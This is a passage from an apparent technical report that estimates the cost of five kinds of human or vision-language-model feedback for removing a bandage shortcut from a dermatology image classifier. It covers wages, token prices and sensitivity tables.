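Those validation images could also train the model directly. *Last Layer Re-Training* uses them to retrain a network's last layer, without any feedback on explanations. A fair test of the annotator's contribution should therefore include a model retrained on the same 200 validation images with their labels but no masks or marks. If that model does as well as the one with feedback, the labels alone were enough.

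## Comparing the costs on one worked case

For the bandage classifier, the two cheapest forms of feedback are boxes on 1% of the images and a concept direction. Each costs less than $300 under the assumptions below, nearly all of it for an engineer's time. Outlining every lesion costs about $1,240, and verdicts on counterfactuals cost about $1,900.

The project has the 3,600 training images that Koebler and colleagues used, 910 of them with a bandage. The team already knows that bandages are the shortcut, and it has one expert, a dermatologist. Crowd workers give most of the feedback, because anyone can recognise a bandage, and the dermatologist checks a sample. The cost of each option is:

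$$\text{total} = \text{set-up} + (\text{pieces} \times \text{time per piece} \times \text{wage}) + \text{model fees} + \text{checking}$$

### Wages and other inputs

Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8. The budget uses $12 and leaves out the fee that Prolific adds. Prolific also cites research suggesting that researchers need to pay about $12.50 an hour for a study that takes up to 15 minutes, and about $16 an hour for one that takes 30.

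Dermatologists in the United States earned a median of $158.04 an hour in May 2025, 13 times the crowd wage, according to official figures quoted in Wagedex's *Dermatologist Salary*. The median covers only employees, so a consultant could well charge more.

The budget assumes the engineer earns twice the average US wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts that average at $69,770 a year, so the engineer costs about $67 an hour.

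| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining a lesion | 79 s | Measured, on everyday objects |
| Drawing a box | 7 s | Measured, on everyday objects |
| Judging a counterfactual pair | 5 s | Assumed |
| Marking whether an image has a bandage | 4 s | Assumed |
| Checking one piece of feedback | 5 s | Assumed |
| Generating one counterfactual | 50 s on an A100 processor | Measured, on other images |
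| Renting an A100 | $2 an hour | Assumed |
| Crowd worker | $12 an hour | Recommended minimum |
| Dermatologist | $158 an hour | Official statistics |
| Engineer | $67 an hour | Assumed |
| Set-up | 4 to 24 hours | Assumed |
| Text and images per vision-language assessment | 4,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | Assumed |

### What a vision-language model charges

Companies charge for these models by the token, a small chunk of text or image. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, an image uses one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, counting partial blocks as whole ones, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels uses 8 × 8 = 64 tokens. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the count by 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra, so the same image uses 7 × 7 × 1.2 ≈ 59 tokens.

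Koebler and colleagues' critic receives three such images for each training image it assesses. For 1,024 training images, that is about 197,000 image tokens, which cost $0.79 at $4 per million, far less than the written prompts and answers cost.

The table applies the assumed token counts to prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud. The GPT-6 Luna price comes from an older OpenAI list from September 2026.

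| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fee for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $37 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $18 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1 |

The length of the answers is the least certain part of the estimate. Google, for example, charges for a model's reasoning as output, so 5,000 extra tokens of reasoning per image would raise the fee for Gemini 4 Argon from $37 to about $140.

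Choosing the cheapest model saves at most $73, about the cost of an hour of the engineer's time. Verdict accuracy has varied widely between models, so it makes more sense to choose one by testing its verdicts. Larger images may also be worth paying for, because Anthropic warns of mistakes on images smaller than 200 pixels, and 224 is just above that. Using 1,000-by-1,000-pixel images would add about $15 with Claude Opus 5.5.

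Anthropic and OpenAI advise against relying on their models to interpret specialised medical scans such as CTs. Recognising a bandage in a photograph is much easier, but the warnings are a good reason not to let the model decide which features of a lesion matter.

### The five options

The options differ in how much feedback they need:

- **Masks:** crowd workers outline the lesion in all 3,600 images.
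- **Boxes:** they draw a box around the lesion in 36 images chosen at random.
- **Counterfactual verdicts:** they judge 4,000 pairs, roughly the number that Delzer and Bender's procedure needed for a dataset of 1,000 images. They only have to say whether the lesion itself has changed.
- **Concept direction:** they find 60 benign images with a bandage and 60 without. Half of the benign images have one, so this means looking at about 120.
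- **Vision-language verdicts:** Claude Opus 5.5 assesses 1,024 images.

The dermatologist then checks up to 100 pieces of feedback from each source, and checking 100 takes about eight minutes. This covers all 36 boxes, the 100 top-ranked images for the concept direction, and 100 regions for the vision-language model.

The assumed set-up time is 4 hours for masks, boxes and the concept direction, 8 hours for the vision-language model, and 24 hours for the counterfactuals, which need a generative model trained on the project's own images. The fee for counterfactuals covers 56 hours of computing to generate them and an assumed 44 hours to train the generative model.

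| Option | Set-up | Feedback | Model fees | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks on every image | $268 | $948 | – | $22 | $1,238 |
| Boxes on 1% | $268 | $1 | – | $8 | $277 |
| Counterfactual verdicts | $1,608 | $67 | $200 | $22 | $1,897 |
| Concept direction | $268 | $2 | – | $22 | $292 |
| Vision-language verdicts | $536 | – | $37 | $22 | $595 |

The set-up hours are guesses, and they make up most of the cost of every option except masks. For a team that already had working code, the totals without set-up would be $9 for boxes, $24 for the concept direction, $59 for vision-language verdicts, $289 for counterfactual verdicts and $970 for masks. The three cheapest options stay in the same order, but masks become the most expensive. With the other figures unchanged, counterfactual verdicts cost less than masks if set-up for the verdicts takes under about 14 hours.

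Masks could cost much less than $1,238, since the team knows what the shortcut is. Crowd workers could spend four hours sorting the images by whether they contain a bandage, then outline the bandages in the 910 that do. The feedback would then cost $288 instead of $948. The cost of masks could also be higher, because the 79 seconds per outline cover only tracing, and at $16 an hour the lesion outlines alone would cost $1,264.

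All five options also need validation and test images from every group, which the table leaves out. Finding 150 real images of malignant lesions with bandages could take crowd workers 30 hours and cost $360, more than the budget for boxes. Pasting bandages into clean images would avoid most of this.

### The options do not buy the same improvement

No study has run all five options on the same data, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. Only vision-language verdicts have a published worst-group result on this training set. The evidence for boxes comes from waterbirds, the evidence for concept directions on real bandages is mostly attribution maps, and the tests of counterfactual verdicts used other shortcuts. Even a full set of masks does not guarantee success, as Friedrich and colleagues found with their skin-lesion classifier.

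A team can still use the prices to decide what to try first. Boxes and a concept direction together cost about $570, slightly less than vision-language verdicts alone, and the team could use the same test images to check whether either had worked.

An even simpler option is to remove the shortcut from the data, which Tao and Shokri argue is more effective than penalising the model for using it, if the shortcut is known. The team could ask crowd workers to mark which images contain a bandage, then train only on the 2,690 that don't. At four seconds per image, the labelling takes four hours and costs $48, although Koebler and colleagues describe such labels as far more laborious than writing class descriptions.

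The drawback is that the classifier loses half its benign images and, like the one Nauta and colleagues retrained without patches, may still fail when a bandage appears.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one assumption in each row. It includes set-up and rounds the totals to the nearest $10.

| Change | Masks | Boxes | Counterfactual verdicts | Concept direction | Vision-language verdicts |
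|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,240 | $280 | $1,900 | $290 | $600 |
| A second shortcut appears | $1,240 | $280 | $1,900 | $450 | $600 |
| The shortcut has no location | Out | Out | $1,900 | $290 | Out |
| Nobody knows the shortcut | $1,240 | $280 | $1,900 | Out | $600, untested |
| Only an expert can judge | $12,780 | $290 | $2,710 | $310 | Out |
| No outside model allowed | $1,240 | $280 | $1,900 | $290 | $1,130, run locally |

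Suppose a quarter of the images also contain a ruler, which the model could use as a second shortcut. Masks, boxes and vision-language verdicts that focus on the lesion already exclude any ruler outside it. Counterfactual verdicts can also cover rulers if the generator can draw them, but they may need another round, which costs about $180.

Only the concept direction definitely needs new feedback. Finding the examples costs $3, checking the new ranking costs $22, and choosing a layer and a penalty takes two more hours of engineering, which cost $134. Boxes become clearly the cheapest option, and with a third shortcut of the same kind, the concept direction would cost slightly more than vision-language verdicts. A rare artifact might rule out the concept direction. If only 1% of the images had a ruler, the dataset would contain 36 examples, not 60.

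If the feature has no location in the image, as with a scanner's tint, masks, boxes and vision-language verdicts won't work, so the concept direction becomes the cheapest option. It may need even less labelling than before if the files record which scanner took each image. Otherwise, a labeller has to be able to see the tint. Counterfactual verdicts are still possible but cost more than six times as much as the concept direction.

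If nobody knows what the shortcut is, the team can't label examples of it and so can't fit a concept direction. Drawing boxes around the lesion is still possible and is the cheapest option, but the team may not find out whether it worked, because it can't define the groups to test. Counterfactuals can reveal the shortcut as well as correct it, which may justify their price. The team could instead search for the shortcut first and then fit a concept direction. Fitting the direction costs about $1,600 less than using counterfactuals, which would pay for ten hours of the dermatologist's help with the search.

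**If only an expert can judge**, the dermatologist has to give all the feedback at $158 an hour. Masks would cost ten times as much and take 79 hours, about two working weeks. Boxes need only four minutes of feedback and the concept direction eight, so their costs hardly change. The 4,000 counterfactual verdicts would cost $878 instead of $67, although 300, the number a person gave for the follicle images, would cost $66.

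Vision-language models can no longer supply the verdicts, because we now assume that a general-purpose model can't judge the images. The dermatologist could judge all 7,168 regions instead, which would take ten hours and cost about $1,570.

If the team can't send images to another company, it can't use any of the models in the price table. It could run Llama 4 Scout on its own machines, but Koebler and colleagues used outside hosting companies for that model, so their experiment doesn't show what running it locally would cost. Assuming eight more hours of set-up and $40 of computing, the total would be about $1,130.

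Such a ban would often exclude online crowd workers too. If employees earning the average US wage outlined the lesions instead, masks would cost about $2,940, while boxes and the concept direction would cost only a few dollars more than before. If the images only have to stay within a particular country or region, outside models may still be an option. Anthropic charges 10% more to process data only in the United States, which would add about $4, and OpenAI and Google have similar surcharges for regional processing.

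Several of these changes can occur together. In the rat follicle case, nobody could outline the hidden shortcut, and judging the images took some expertise. Of the five options, only counterfactual verdicts would remain, even though they are the most expensive in the original case.
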